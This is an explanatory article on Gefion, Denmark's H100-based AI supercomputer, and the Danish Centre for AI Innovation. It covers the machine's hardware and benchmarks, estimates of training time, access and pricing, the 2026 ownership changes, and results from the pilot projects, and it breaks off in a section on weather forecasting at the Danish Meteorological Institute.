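# Gefion, Denmark's AI supercomputer, and the Danish Centre for AI Innovation

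## What Gefion is and how much it can compute

Gefion is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence in Copenhagen. It consists mainly of 1,528 NVIDIA H100 chips and has been running since October 2024. It belongs to the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), a company that the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Denmark's state investment fund, EIFO, set up to run it. Gefion is named after a Norse goddess of agriculture and prosperity, whose name may mean "the giving one".

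Universities, companies and public bodies use time on the machine instead of buying such chips themselves. Its backers call this "sovereign" computing. How meaningful that term is depends partly on who controls the machine and partly on how much it can do, which comes first here.

### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) has at most some dozens of powerful cores, each able to run long, varied lists of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table can be calculated independently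 of the others.

Training produces an AI model from data. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Then it repeats the process with the next batch. Inference is running the finished model for its users, without changing its parameters.

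The two kinds of work make different demands on hardware. A service can spread its users' requests over many servers that need to exchange little data with each other. Training a large model is a single job in which hundreds of GPUs must exchange their results after every step, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. An AI supercomputer therefore needs a network fast enough for its GPUs to work as a single machine.

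### Why the foundation wanted one

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and gives large grants for research. Morten Bache's August 2024 slides, *Gefion AI supercomputer*, give the foundation's reasons for building a computer. Researchers at the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, had told the foundation that they were "often forced to collaborate with foreign colleagues" who had large GPU facilities. Danish institutions had been buying GPUs in small, uncoordinated lots, and Bache concluded that big AI projects were impossible in Denmark. The alternative was one national machine with professional staff.

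Sweden was the point of comparison for Denmark. By Bache's figures, the Wallenberg Foundation was spending about DKK 200 million a year on AI and digital research in Sweden through a single programme, roughly as much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation spent in the field each year. But the Wallenberg Foundation had also paid for Berzelius, a national supercomputer for AI research, with a SEK 300 million grant in 2020, and Denmark had no equivalent. Bache put the Wallenberg Foundation's total investment in GPUs at about DKK 250 million.

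This is a funder's case for its own project, and the foundation lists the Pioneer Centre among its initiatives. The launch statement, Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational*, cites a wider consultation that also found computing power to be a main obstacle, but doesn't say how many projects had stalled. Somewhat better evidence came in the autumn of 2024, when DCAI offered selected projects free use of Gefion for up to three months and received more than 50 proposals within three weeks. Free computing would attract applicants anyway, but these had to show tested code that already ran well on many connected GPUs, which few people have.

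### Founding, partners and leadership

The foundation spent 2023 planning. Its staff mapped the need and held a workshop with researchers, and its board endorsed a GPU project and then negotiations with a partner. Bache's list of outside advisers and contractors already includes NVIDIA and Eviden, which later supplied and installed the machine. The public announcement followed in March 2024, at both the national gallery in Copenhagen, with King Frederik X and Danish ministers present, and NVIDIA's GTC conference in Silicon Valley.

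The foundation committed about DKK 600 million (EUR 81 million) towards the initial costs. EIFO invested DKK 100 million (EUR 13 million) and took 15% of DCAI. The two remained the owners until November 2026, when the IT company Netcompany agreed to buy a stake. Eviden, part of the French group Atos, assembled the system. The data centre company Digital Realty houses it in Copenhagen, where it runs on what the foundation describes as fully renewable electricity.

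NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, switched on Gefion with the King and DCAI's chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, at a ceremony that the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2024) announced on 23 October. Carlsten said the work had taken only six months from announcement to completion. The launch opened a pilot phase for a few chosen projects, and general access came later.

Carlsten had been in the post for about two months. The Quantum Insider's *Nadia Carlsten Leaves SandboxAQ to Lead Denmark’s First AI Supercomputer Initiative* (2024) reported her appointment in mid-August. According to EIFO, she had led the launch of Amazon's first quantum computing services and then worked at SandboxAQ, a Google spin-out that combines AI with quantum technology. She stepped down in early 2026. DCAI called this a natural point of transition, with Gefion now operating at scale, and its announcement named no successor.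 By June she had a new job in the United States, leading a former shoe company that has turned to AI, according to Christiansen's *Supercomputers tidligere chef skifter til skofirma med AI-drømme* (2026). Computerworld's *Topchef for den danske supercomputer Gefion fratræder* (2026) reported in August that Ali Syed, a senior executive who had helped build the infrastructure around Gefion, had left too. DCAI lost two of the people who had built it up in the year it was preparing to expand.

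### From one chip to 191 servers

Gefion follows the DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard design for joining many of its eight-GPU servers into one supercomputer. DCAI's *First Gefion competition*, the call for pilot projects, describes the parts. Each server, a DGX H100, has eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Its two 56-core Intel processors, with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, prepare the data and run everything that does not suit a GPU. Gefion has 191 of these servers, for a total of 1,528 GPUs and about 122 terabytes of GPU memory.

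Two networks connect Gefion's GPUs. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. Data travel between servers over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, which is fast but much slower than NVLink. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter language model take up 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. Training also has to store corrections and running averages for every parameter, and a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter brings the total to about 1.1 terabytes. That nearly fills the GPU memory of two servers before the program has loaded any data. Because InfiniBand is slower, programmers try to split a model so that the parts that exchange the most data are in the same server, and use InfiniBand for the less frequent exchanges.

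Users normally submit a job to a queue rather than logging in to a particular GPU. A scheduling program called SLURM starts the job when enough servers are free.

Storage matters because GPUs do no work while they wait for data. Gefion originally had 7 petabytes (7 million gigabytes) of storage, supplied by the American company DDN. It came seventh among production systems on the IO500, a ranking of how fast supercomputers read and write data, according to DCAI's *Denmark’s new AI supercomputer Gefion ranked as 7th fastest storage systems*. DCAI has since added a storage service built on technology from the company WEKA, and now says the service has a capacity of 110 petabytes.

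StorageNewsletter's *DCAI Becomes One of the First in Europe to Receive Nvidia DGX* reported DCAI's announcement that it would be the first in Denmark to receive NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server for training and inference from the generation after the H100. In March 2026, DCAI's web page *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale* gave the total as "more than 1,540 GPUs", a mix of H100 and B300. EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator*, from November 2026, still gives 1,528 H100s. Both figures can be right, since the second covers only the original chips. A DGX B300 holds eight GPUs, so two would bring the total to 1,544. This suggests that DCAI has two, but its page does not break the number down. Sixteen B300s would add only a few per cent to Gefion's computing power, even if each does the work of several H100s.

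DCAI plans to spend a quarter of a billion kroner on new hardware for Gefion from October, according to Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (2026).

### What the TOP500 score measures

People usually compare supercomputers by their rank on the TOP500, a list published every June and November. The rank depends on one test, Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. The score is in flops, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. One petaflops is 10^15 operations per second, and a teraflops is a thousandth of that.

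TOP500's record of the machine, *Gefion*, lists a score of 66.59 petaflops, against a theoretical peak of 100.63, and a power draw of 1,753 kilowatts. In a second run, tuned to save energy, Gefion reached 48.51 petaflops on 1,082 kilowatts, making it 27% slower but using 38% less power. According to the record, the ranked run solved 3.648 million equations with as many unknowns. At eight bytes per number, the coefficients take up about 106 terabytes, which just fits into the GPUs' combined memory. Solving the equations takes about 3.2 × 10^19 operations, so the run lasted about eight minutes.

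The score has stayed the same while other machines have overtaken it.

| TOP500 list | Gefion's rank |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 21st |
| June 2025 | 29th |
| November 2025 | 34th |
| June 2026 | 43rd |

Arrhenius, a new Swedish machine, ranks one place above Gefion on the June 2026 list, which renews the comparison with Sweden that helped start the Gefion project. TOP500 (2026) lists Arrhenius at 66.82 petaflops, almost the same speed as Gefion, on 1,088 kilowatts, which is 38% less power. Arrhenius runs on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines an NVIDIA CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the saving does not come from a newer generation of GPU.

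The latest list, of November 2026, has only 27 new systems, the lowest number ever (TOP500, 2026). With so few newcomers, Gefion is unlikely to fall steeply again. Shilov (2026) links the shortage, in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. Most of these data centres are never submitted to the TOP500, so Gefion's 43rd place is a poor guide to its rank among the world's AI machines.

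Linpack also doesn't measure how fast a machine trains AI models, mainly because of precision. It requires 64-bit numbers, accurate to about sixteen decimal digits, because small errors can add up in a long calculation. Neural networks work with much less precision, so developers usually train them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the H100 has special circuits for this. Gefion's theoretical peak on the TOP500 is about 66 teraflops per GPU. NVIDIA rates the same chip at about 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, fifteen times as much.

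A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows mixed precision and resembles AI work more closely than Linpack does. A system's scores on the two can differ widely. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese system of NVIDIA servers, reached 3.3 exaflops (3,300 petaflops) on HPL-MxP. Its Linpack score is 135 petaflops.

Gefion is much slower on HPCG, a test that spends most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory, as many physical simulations do. It reaches 0.75 petaflops, about 1% of its Linpack score. Gefion still ranked 29th on HPCG in June 2026, well above its place on the main list, because nearly every supercomputer does badly on the test.

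### How large a model Gefion could train

To estimate how long a training run takes, we need the speed of a chip, the number of chips, and the share of the theoretical speed that a real program reaches. This estimate is ours, not DCAI's.

For the speed, 989 teraflops is the right figure for ordinary training. NVIDIA also advertises one twice as high, but it assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a table because they are zeros. For the share, 40% is reasonable. Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported 38 to 43% for its largest model, on up to 16,384 H100s. The calculation is then

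1,528 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6 × 10^17 operations per second.

Dividing the size of a training run by this number gives the time it takes. The figures in the table apply if a single project has all the H100s day and night, without breakdowns.

| Operations in the training run | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 26 days | 19 days | 15 days |
| 10^25 | 255 days | about 190 days | 153 days |
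| 10^26 | 7.0 years | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |

The middle row, 10^25 operations, is a threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that carries systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. Gefion would need about half a year to perform that many. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released three months before Gefion's launch, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy the entire machine for two years.

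A run of 10^26 operations is infeasible on Gefion because it would take more than five years, and the chips would be several generations old by the end. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs up to twice as fast, could shorten these times, though seldom by half. The estimate also covers only the final run, and developers use a good deal of computing on experiments before it.

Gefion can train smaller models in days. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 11 days on Gefion. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about one day to train on the same text. Adapting an existing model to Danish or to hospital records usually takes far less time than that.

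However, no ordinary customer gets the whole machine. Gefion was close to full capacity by November 2026, DCAI's chair, Nana Bule, said, according to EconoTimes. A project with a tenth of the GPUs would need about 190 days for a run of 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

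## Who may use Gefion and who pays for it

DCAI sells Gefion's capacity in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The original 1,528 GPUs can supply about 13.4 million GPU hours a year if they run continuously. Users may have to be eligible, be selected and find the money. DCAI initially set conditions on all three, but it has since dropped most of the eligibility and selection conditions for customers who pay for their own use, so money is now their main obstacle.

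In August 2026, Computerworld's *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* reported a new cluster of 16 servers with eight B300s each, whereas DCAI's figures from March imply only two servers. These 128 faster chips add about 1.1 million GPU hours a year, a small increase in the total.

### How the conditions changed

Under the August 2024 plan in Bache's slides, users would have to have a Danish affiliation, accept a charter on ethics and other matters, get approval from an access committee, and pay. Companies would pay the full cost and academics a reduced rate. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and other funders could also set up pools of GPU hours that researchers could use for free.

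Projects in the autumn 2024 pilot did not have to pay to use Gefion, but selection was still strict. Foreign partners could join a project if its main activity was in Denmark. DCAI did not allow sensitive data and refused proposals to run commercial production services, which would have used GPUs for inference for a company's customers. A committee under Carlsten, then chief executive, judged the proposals partly on what Gefion's own staff could learn from them. It chose six of more than 50 proposals, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

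By June 2025, DCAI's home page, *Innovative solutions to the world's biggest problems*, described Gefion as "available to everyone", public or private, for a fee based on GPU use, and did not repeat the requirement for a Danish affiliation. By August, according to DCAI's *37 New Research Projects to Use Denmark's AI Supercomputer Gefion*, the machine was running on a commercial basis and researchers could buy time without an application or approval. Committees still choose projects, but only when someone other than the user pays.

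### The routes now open

| Route | Eligible users | Selection | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase from DCAI | Companies, public bodies, researchers | None for researchers who pay | Market-based, no public price |
| Foundation voucher (2025 round) | Researchers with a PhD at Danish non-profit institutions | Internal committee of the foundation | Nothing, up to the hours granted |
| Pioneer Centre sandbox | Affiliates of the centre, normally with a PhD | Centre staff approve the affiliation | No fee listed |

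DCAI sells two main products. DCAI's *Gefion AI Cloud* describes the first, a service for getting started quickly, with an internet connection, shared GPUs and ready-made tools such as open-source language models and Weights & Biases, a program for tracking training runs. Customers with stricter requirements can move to the second, which DCAI's *Gefion Confidential* presents as a secure environment with its own data storage, where all data stay in Denmark. DCAI markets the pair as a path "from pilot to production", so it now seeks the commercial services that it turned away in 2024.

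Other companies sell access too. TDC Erhverv, the business arm of the Danish telecoms company TDC, markets Gefion to companies and public institutions under a partnership that DCAI announced in *Danish AI supercomputer set to accelerate digitalization and the use of AI*. Netcompany has run its AI platform, EASLEY AI, on Gefion since December 2025, so a public authority can use the supercomputer without dealing with DCAI directly.

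Since May 2026 customers have also been able to reach Gefion through Servicefabric, a network run by Digital Realty, whose data centre houses the machine. The network connects data centres, clouds and IT systems in more than 600 locations. According to doi.dk's *Companies and researchers now have access to Danish AI supercomputer* (2026), Servicefabric helps organisations whose data and systems are abroad or in a public cloud. Customers who connect this way still have to buy GPU hours.

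The Novo Nordisk Foundation's vouchers are grants of GPU hours. The 2025 round had a budget of DKK 50 million, according to the foundation's guidelines for applicants, *Grants for access to the Gefion AI Supercomputer* (2025). Researchers could apply from 25 April to 21 May. They needed a PhD, a post or affiliation at a Danish university, hospital or other non-profit research institution, and evidence that they or their team could work on a supercomputer. The committee considered the need for large-scale computing, the maturity of the project, its likely scientific impact and its fit with the foundation's strategy. Winners had six months to use their hours.

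Thirty-seven projects won. Of the recipients on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's list, 20 work at the University of Copenhagen or the Technical University of Denmark, six at Aarhus University and five at hospitals. The foundation's web page for the programme lists dates only for the 2025 round.

The Pioneer Centre for AI, known as P1, offers its affiliates a sandbox, a small part of Gefion for developing and testing programs. As of August 2026, the sandbox had 16 H100 GPUs in two servers, about 1% of the original machine. P1 normally lets each person run two jobs at once with two GPUs each, so four people at their limit use all 16. Users need a Danish university email address and normally a PhD, though students and research assistants can get access with written approval from a senior member of the centre.

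Four GPUs are enough to find faults in a training program but seldom enough for the training itself. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 41,000 GPU hours, or 14 months on four GPUs. P1 says the sandbox is for preparing programs to run on full servers. Anyone who wants those servers needs separate funding, such as a foundation voucher.

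### When sensitive data became permissible

The pilot's ban on sensitive data excluded most hospital researchers, since clinical research almost always uses such data. Bache had expected Gefion to become useful to them around 2026, after certification.

The first outside check was a privacy audit of Gefion, whose completion DCAI (2025) announced slightly earlier, on 23 October 2025. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a standard for independent auditors' reports on matters other than accounts, and checked DCAI's data handling against the principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. DCAI did not specify whether the report covered the design of its controls on a single date or their operation over a period.

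DCAI had also passed the first stage of an audit for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In that stage, auditors mainly check that an organisation has its policies and plans in place, and in the next they check that staff follow them. An independent firm awarded the full certificate, which DCAI (2025) announced on 18 December. The broader claim that Gefion complies fully with the GDPR and with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, comes from DCAI itself.

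The exact date DCAI lifted the ban is unclear. Several of the vouchers went to projects on patient data, including one at Rigshospitalet, a large Copenhagen hospital, that analyses patients' genomes. The foundation planned to issue the vouchers in late June 2025, and they expired after six months. So unless these teams got an extension, either DCAI admitted patient data before it had the certificate or the teams had only days to use their hours. By August 2026 DCAI allowed personal data, even in the sandbox.

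A certificate doesn't make a research project lawful, because under the GDPR the hospital or university that decides how to use the data is still responsible for having a legal basis and a proper agreement with DCAI. P1 therefore tells sandbox users to have their data-processing paperwork ready before they upload anything.

### What a GPU hour costs

DCAI gives no price per GPU hour on its product pages. It describes the price of Gefion AI Cloud as "market-aligned" and adjustable to the customer's needs. The voucher guidelines give no hourly price either. They list the total in kroner, but applicants were to request GPU hours, so an outsider cannot convert one into the other.

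If the foundation handed out the full DKK 50 million, the 37 projects received an average of about DKK 1.35 million each. How much computing that buys depends on the price. Cloud companies commonly charged two to four dollars an hour for an H100 in 2025, or roughly DKK 13 to 26. The table uses assumed prices in or near that range.

| Assumed price per GPU hour | Hours in an average voucher | GPUs it keeps busy for six months | Share of all H100 hours in six months, 37 vouchers together |
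|---|---|---|---|
| DKK 10 | 135,000 | 31 | 75% |
| DKK 20 | 68,000 | 15 | 37% |
| DKK 30 | 45,000 | 10 | 25% |

At DKK 20 per GPU hour, an average voucher would pay for training the 7-billion-parameter model described above once and leave about 26,000 GPU hours for experiments. The vouchers would also have taken up a large part of the machine's capacity while they lasted, so the foundation is a major source of Gefion's academic demand as well as its main owner.

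### Researchers without a computing budget

DCAI has advertised Gefion as offering "equal access for all sectors". Even if the same rules apply to everyone, some users are less able to pay. A drug company can buy GPU hours from its research budget, while a university group may have a grant that covers only salaries and laboratory work, leaving it no money for time on Gefion. The EU's AI factories, by contrast, offer many of their users free time.

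DCAI concedes much of this. When the foundation awarded the vouchers, DCAI wrote that budgeting for computing was still unfamiliar to many researchers and that the foundation's programme "bridges an important funding gap". The foundation had addressed the issue a year earlier, when Bache told researchers that computing "is not free" and that someone has to pay for it. He asked them to include computing and data storage in the budget of every project the foundation funds.

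There is a good case for charging users, because electricity, staff and replacement chips cost money whoever uses the machine, and a price discourages people from reserving a hundred GPUs when ten would do. But budgeting for computing helps only with future grants, since a project that settled its budget in 2023 can't add a line for Gefion. Other funders also have to accept the expense.

The vouchers support only medicine, the life sciences, sustainability, and the natural and technical sciences, so a historian or sociologist with a large archive to analyse would struggle to qualify. PhD students could not apply in their own name. Vouchers do not cover salaries, so a group with no experience of supercomputers has to pay a programmer with other money. Start-ups are not eligible for either the voucher scheme or the sandbox.

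The 2024 plan included a reduced academic rate, which would have answered the objection more directly. But on its home page in June 2025, DCAI told research projects to budget at current market rates until it had set final prices, and did not mention a discount. DCAI may now offer academics a discount, but it has not advertised one prominently.

### The November 2026 financing

On 10 November 2026, DCAI's owners announced about DKK 500 million in new capital. Netcompany, Denmark's largest IT company, agreed to invest DKK 325 million, EIFO intended to add DKK 150 million, and the foundation planned to contribute an undisclosed sum. *Netcompany skyder 325 mio. kr. i dansk supercomputer* (Elkjær, 2026) reported that Netcompany is buying new shares, so its money goes to DCAI and not to the existing owners.

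The price valued DCAI at DKK 875 million before the new investment, according to EconoTimes, which drew on Netcompany's stock exchange filing and the partners' announcement. Netcompany called the agreement unconditional and expected it to close later that day. The press reports date from that morning, so they don't show whether it did.

Based on the published figures, if DKK 325 million buys 23.7% of the company, the whole company is worth about DKK 1,371 million after the round. Subtracting its earlier value and the contributions of Netcompany and EIFO leaves about DKK 20 million as the foundation's contribution.

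| Owner | New money (DKK million) | Implied stake before | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 20 (implied) | 80% | 52.6% |
| EIFO | 150 | 20% | 23.7% |
| Netcompany | 325 | 0% | 23.7% |

EIFO started with a 15% stake, in line with what the two founders paid in. Adding DKK 150 million on Netcompany's terms would have raised that to about 20.5%, less than the implied 23.7%. The published figures don't show whether EIFO may have acquired more shares between 2024 and 2026 or paid less per share than Netcompany; they fit either explanation.

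The foundation keeps its majority but loses the power to change the company's articles alone, assuming that all shares carry equal votes. Danish company law normally requires two-thirds of the votes for such a change. The foundation's 80% stake was enough, but with 52.6% it needs the support of EIFO or Netcompany.

DCAI's chair, Bule, justified the expansion by saying that Gefion had no spare capacity. EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, projected that Danish demand for AI capacity would grow at least sixfold within five years, or about 43% a year. Both have an interest in the expansion, and EconoTimes reports no usage figures to support their claims. DCAI's actions are consistent with those claims, since Computerworld had reported the planned hardware purchase three weeks before the announcement.

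The partners also expect demand to move from training models to running them. EIFO aims to help organisations go from experimenting with AI to using it in practice, according to B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026). A training job can wait in a queue overnight and frees its GPUs when it ends, but a service that answers citizens' questions needs them continuously. Unless DCAI buys hardware as fast as it signs up such customers, fewer GPUs will be left for researchers who need several hundred for a week.

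### Owners who are also customers and suppliers

Netcompany will be an owner, a customer and a supplier of DCAI. As an owner, it can nominate one of the four directors, and its chief executive, André Rogaczewski, is due to take the seat. As a customer, it runs EASLEY AI on Gefion. It also plans to supply Feniks Governance, software for managing and securing access to the machine. A rival IT company that wants to offer an AI service on Gefion would then depend on Netcompany's software for access. This would be a bigger problem if DCAI let Netcompany's staff see which customers use the machine and how heavily.

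The foundation also has possible conflicts of interest. It controls Novo Nordisk, which Data Centre Magazine's *Denmark Unleashes DGX-Powered Sovereign AI Supercomputer* (2025) describes as a key user of Gefion for drug research. The foundation's internal committee also decides which academics receive vouchers, and some of them work on protein design and other subjects of interest to a drug company. When academics spend the vouchers, the foundation's money goes to a company that it mostly owns. Nothing suggests that the foundation has abused its position, and neither the machine nor the vouchers would exist without its money.

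Some safeguards exist. The foundation promises to treat applications as confidential. The privacy audit and the security certificate cover DCAI's handling of customers' data, and customers and partners can read audit reports in DCAI's online "Trust Center". Danish company law bars directors from taking part in decisions on contracts in which they have a substantial interest that may conflict with the company's, so Rogaczewski would have to stay out of a decision to buy Feniks. Netcompany will also have only one of the four votes on the board.

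DCAI was set up to reinvest all its revenue in the initiative, according to Datacenter Forum's *Danish Centre for AI Innovation*. This gives the owners less reason to raise prices, since they could not take the profit out. But the description dates from when the foundation and EIFO were the only owners. Netcompany is a listed company that is paying for its DCAI shares with borrowed money. Even without taking profit out of DCAI, it could gain from a rise in the shares' value or from selling software and services that run on Gefion.

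These safeguards mostly protect data and contracts, and don't determine who goes first when the machine is full. If Novo Nordisk, a Netcompany service and a university group with an expiring voucher all need the same servers in the same week, who gets them depends on DCAI's contracts and the priorities it sets in its scheduling software. Publishing those priorities would let customers check whether the owners get better terms.

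## What the first users did with it

The first teams to use Gefion were the six that DCAI chose for its pilot in October 2024. Three have reported results. The quantum-computing group at the University of Copenhagen released a preprint with its code and data, while the Danish Meteorological Institute (DMI) and the start-up Go Autonomous described their results only in announcements. Several of the best-known companies to sign up since then have announced agreements but no results.

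### The six pilot projects

| Project | Institution | Aim | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of quantum algorithms | University of Copenhagen | Imitate a 40-qubit quantum computer working on a chemistry problem | Preprint, code and data |
| SAPIEN | DMI | Forecast the weather in minutes instead of hours | Result stated without error figures |
| Document understanding | Go Autonomous | Read text, layout and images together to automate data entry | Result stated without a benchmark |
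| Genomic foundation model | University of Copenhagen, with the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) | Analyse disease mutations and help design vaccines | No separate announcement |
| CO2 reduction in an enzyme | DTU | Simulate how formate dehydrogenase converts CO2 | No separate announcement |
| AI Care Companion | Teton and the University of Copenhagen | Train a healthcare model on large amounts of video | No separate announcement |

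The Novo Nordisk Foundation listed the projects at the launch, and Hogan described most of their aims in *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges*, a post on NVIDIA's blog. The DTU enzyme project planned to use machine-learned force fields, which are neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. They let researchers simulate a chemical reaction without running a slow quantum-mechanical calculation at every step. The genomic model applies the methods behind language models to DNA.

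By late March 2026, DCAI had not published a news item dedicated to the genomic model, the enzyme project or Teton's companion. That doesn't mean the projects failed, since the pilot offered at most three months of computing and academic papers often take more than a year to appear.

### Simulating a 40-qubit quantum computer

The Copenhagen group wanted to know how much computation a future quantum computer would need to solve a chemistry problem. Today's quantum computers make too many errors for such long calculations, so the researchers simulated an error-free one on Gefion. The group planned to go from 36 qubits to 40.

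An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of both. A complete description of several qubits contains one number, called an amplitude, for every possible string of zeros and ones. Two qubits have four such strings (00, 01, 10 and 11), three have eight, and n qubits have 2^n, so each extra qubit doubles the memory. An amplitude takes up 16 bytes, and 40 qubits therefore need

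2^40 × 16 bytes ≈ 17.6 terabytes.

Storing the amplitudes takes about a seventh of the GPU memory in the original Gefion. But Miller, Günther and colleagues needed twice as much, because each GPU stores a share of the amplitudes and keeps an equally large space free to receive those of another GPU. They describe this in *phase2* (2025), a preprint named after their simulation program.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory for the amplitudes | Memory with phase2's extra space |
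|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 69 GB | 137 GB |
| 36 | 69 billion | 1.1 TB | 2.2 TB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 17.6 TB | 35.2 TB |
| 41 | 2.2 trillion | 35.2 TB | 70.4 TB |
| 42 | 4.4 trillion | 70.4 TB | 140.7 TB |

The program splits the amplitudes across GPUs, and the number of GPUs must be a power of two. For 40 qubits the group used 512 GPUs in 64 servers, filling about 69 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. The data would not have fitted on 256. The group stopped at 40 qubits, although the program could have handled 41 on Gefion with 1,024 GPUs. A 42-qubit run would take 2,048, more than Gefion has.

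The chemistry problem concerned NKP-1339, an anticancer compound containing the metal ruthenium, bound to a protein. The group wanted to calculate the ground-state energy, the lowest energy the electrons can have. Chemists use such energies to work out, for example, how strongly a drug binds. A quantum computer could find this energy by letting the electrons' state evolve over time and measuring how it changes. The group simulated only the electrons in a small, important part of the molecule, using two qubits for each orbital, and treated the surroundings with conventional methods that need less computing power.

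The formula for the electrons' energy has 229,140 terms in the 40-qubit version. A quantum computer can't apply them all at once, so it applies them one after another in short time steps. The group's algorithm includes the 3,284 largest terms in every step and picks from the rest at random. Splitting up the evolution in this way causes an error in the energy, which for short steps is roughly

error = C × (length of the step)².

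C depends on the molecule. If C is larger, the steps have to be shorter and the computer needs more of them. For a given permitted error, the number of steps grows with the square root of C. Theorists can calculate an upper limit for C, but they suspected that this limit was far above the actual value.

Miller and colleagues found that for systems of up to 32 qubits, the square root of C was around 100 times smaller than the theoretical limit, so a quantum computer would need about a hundredth as many steps as the limit implies. The constants they list suggest an even bigger difference for most sizes, about a thousandfold at 32 qubits.

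This finding came from simulations of at most 32 qubits, because measuring C takes long simulations, and beyond that size they exceeded the group's computing resources. The longest 32-qubit simulation had 2.8 million operations. The 40-qubit run had 12,600, covered only a single short time step, and was a test of the program. A faulty program would almost certainly have produced an amplitude close to zero, but the group got the expected value.

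A 32-qubit simulation fits into two H100s, so the main finding needed a lot of computing time but not much memory. The whole project, including tests, used about 50,000 GPU hours, or 0.4% of what the original Gefion can supply in a year. One eight-GPU server would have taken almost nine months to do the same work. The group also used 13.3 million CPU core hours, and ran simulations of up to 36 qubits on Euler, a cluster at ETH Zürich. Only the 40-qubit demonstration needed a machine close to Gefion's size. It also needed a fast network, because the exchange of amplitudes between servers limited its speed.

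Danish researchers can also apply for time on LUMI, a larger supercomputer in Finland that belongs to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and share supercomputers. But the GPU version of phase2 uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and LUMI has AMD chips, so the group would have had to adapt its code to run it there.

The program, phase2, may prove as useful as the finding, and the group has released it for others to use. On a single Gefion server, it ran up to 800 times as fast as QuEST, a widely used simulator, when many similar operations could share one exchange of data. Otherwise it was one to ten times as fast. QuEST handles a wider range of tasks.

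DCAI's *Quantum Researchers Break New Ground with the Gefion Supercomputer* goes further than the preprint, calling the work a "breakthrough in drug discovery" that can accurately simulate the docking of an anticancer drug. But the group already had accurate energies from a conventional method and used them to measure the quantum algorithm's error, so it learned about the algorithm but nothing new about how the drug binds. Carlsten, then DCAI's chief executive, also said the project used AI to simulate quantum algorithms, though phase2 contains no AI and uses the GPUs for ordinary high-precision arithmetic.

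A team including researchers from Jülich in Germany had simulated 48 qubits by 2018, using less precise numbers to save memory, so forty was not a world record either. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation Beyond 40 Qubits* (2026) reports that a group in Osaka has since passed 40 in simulations for quantum chemistry.

The engineering software company Ansys also used Gefion for this kind of work, running a 39-qubit simulation of an algorithm for fluid flow on 183 of its 191 servers. Thirty-six of the qubits represented a grid of about 69 billion points. Storing the amplitudes of the 39-qubit state at 16 bytes each would take only 8.8 terabytes, so Ansys probably used nearly the whole machine for speed rather than memory. DCAI's *Go With the Flow* calls the run a foundation for "quantum-accelerated fluid dynamics", but no quantum computer can run the algorithm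 yet.

The Danish company Kvantify hopes to study molecules such as penicillin with "hundreds of qubits", according to DCAI. The method used in Copenhagen could never handle that many, because even 100 qubits would need more memory than all the world's computers have. Kvantify would have to use approximations, whose errors are harder to control.

### Weather forecasts at the Danish Meteorological Institute

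DMI's ordinary forecasts come from a physical model, which starts from observations and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture will move. According to the local news site Nordsøposten, DMI runs a traditional supercomputer and a shared weather model with Ireland, Iceland and the Netherlands. The supercomputer is in Iceland, and a forecast takes several hours.

An AI weather model replaces most of that calculation with patterns learned from past weather. It usually takes the state of the atmosphere at every point on a grid and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next. Errors can build up, but each step is very quick.

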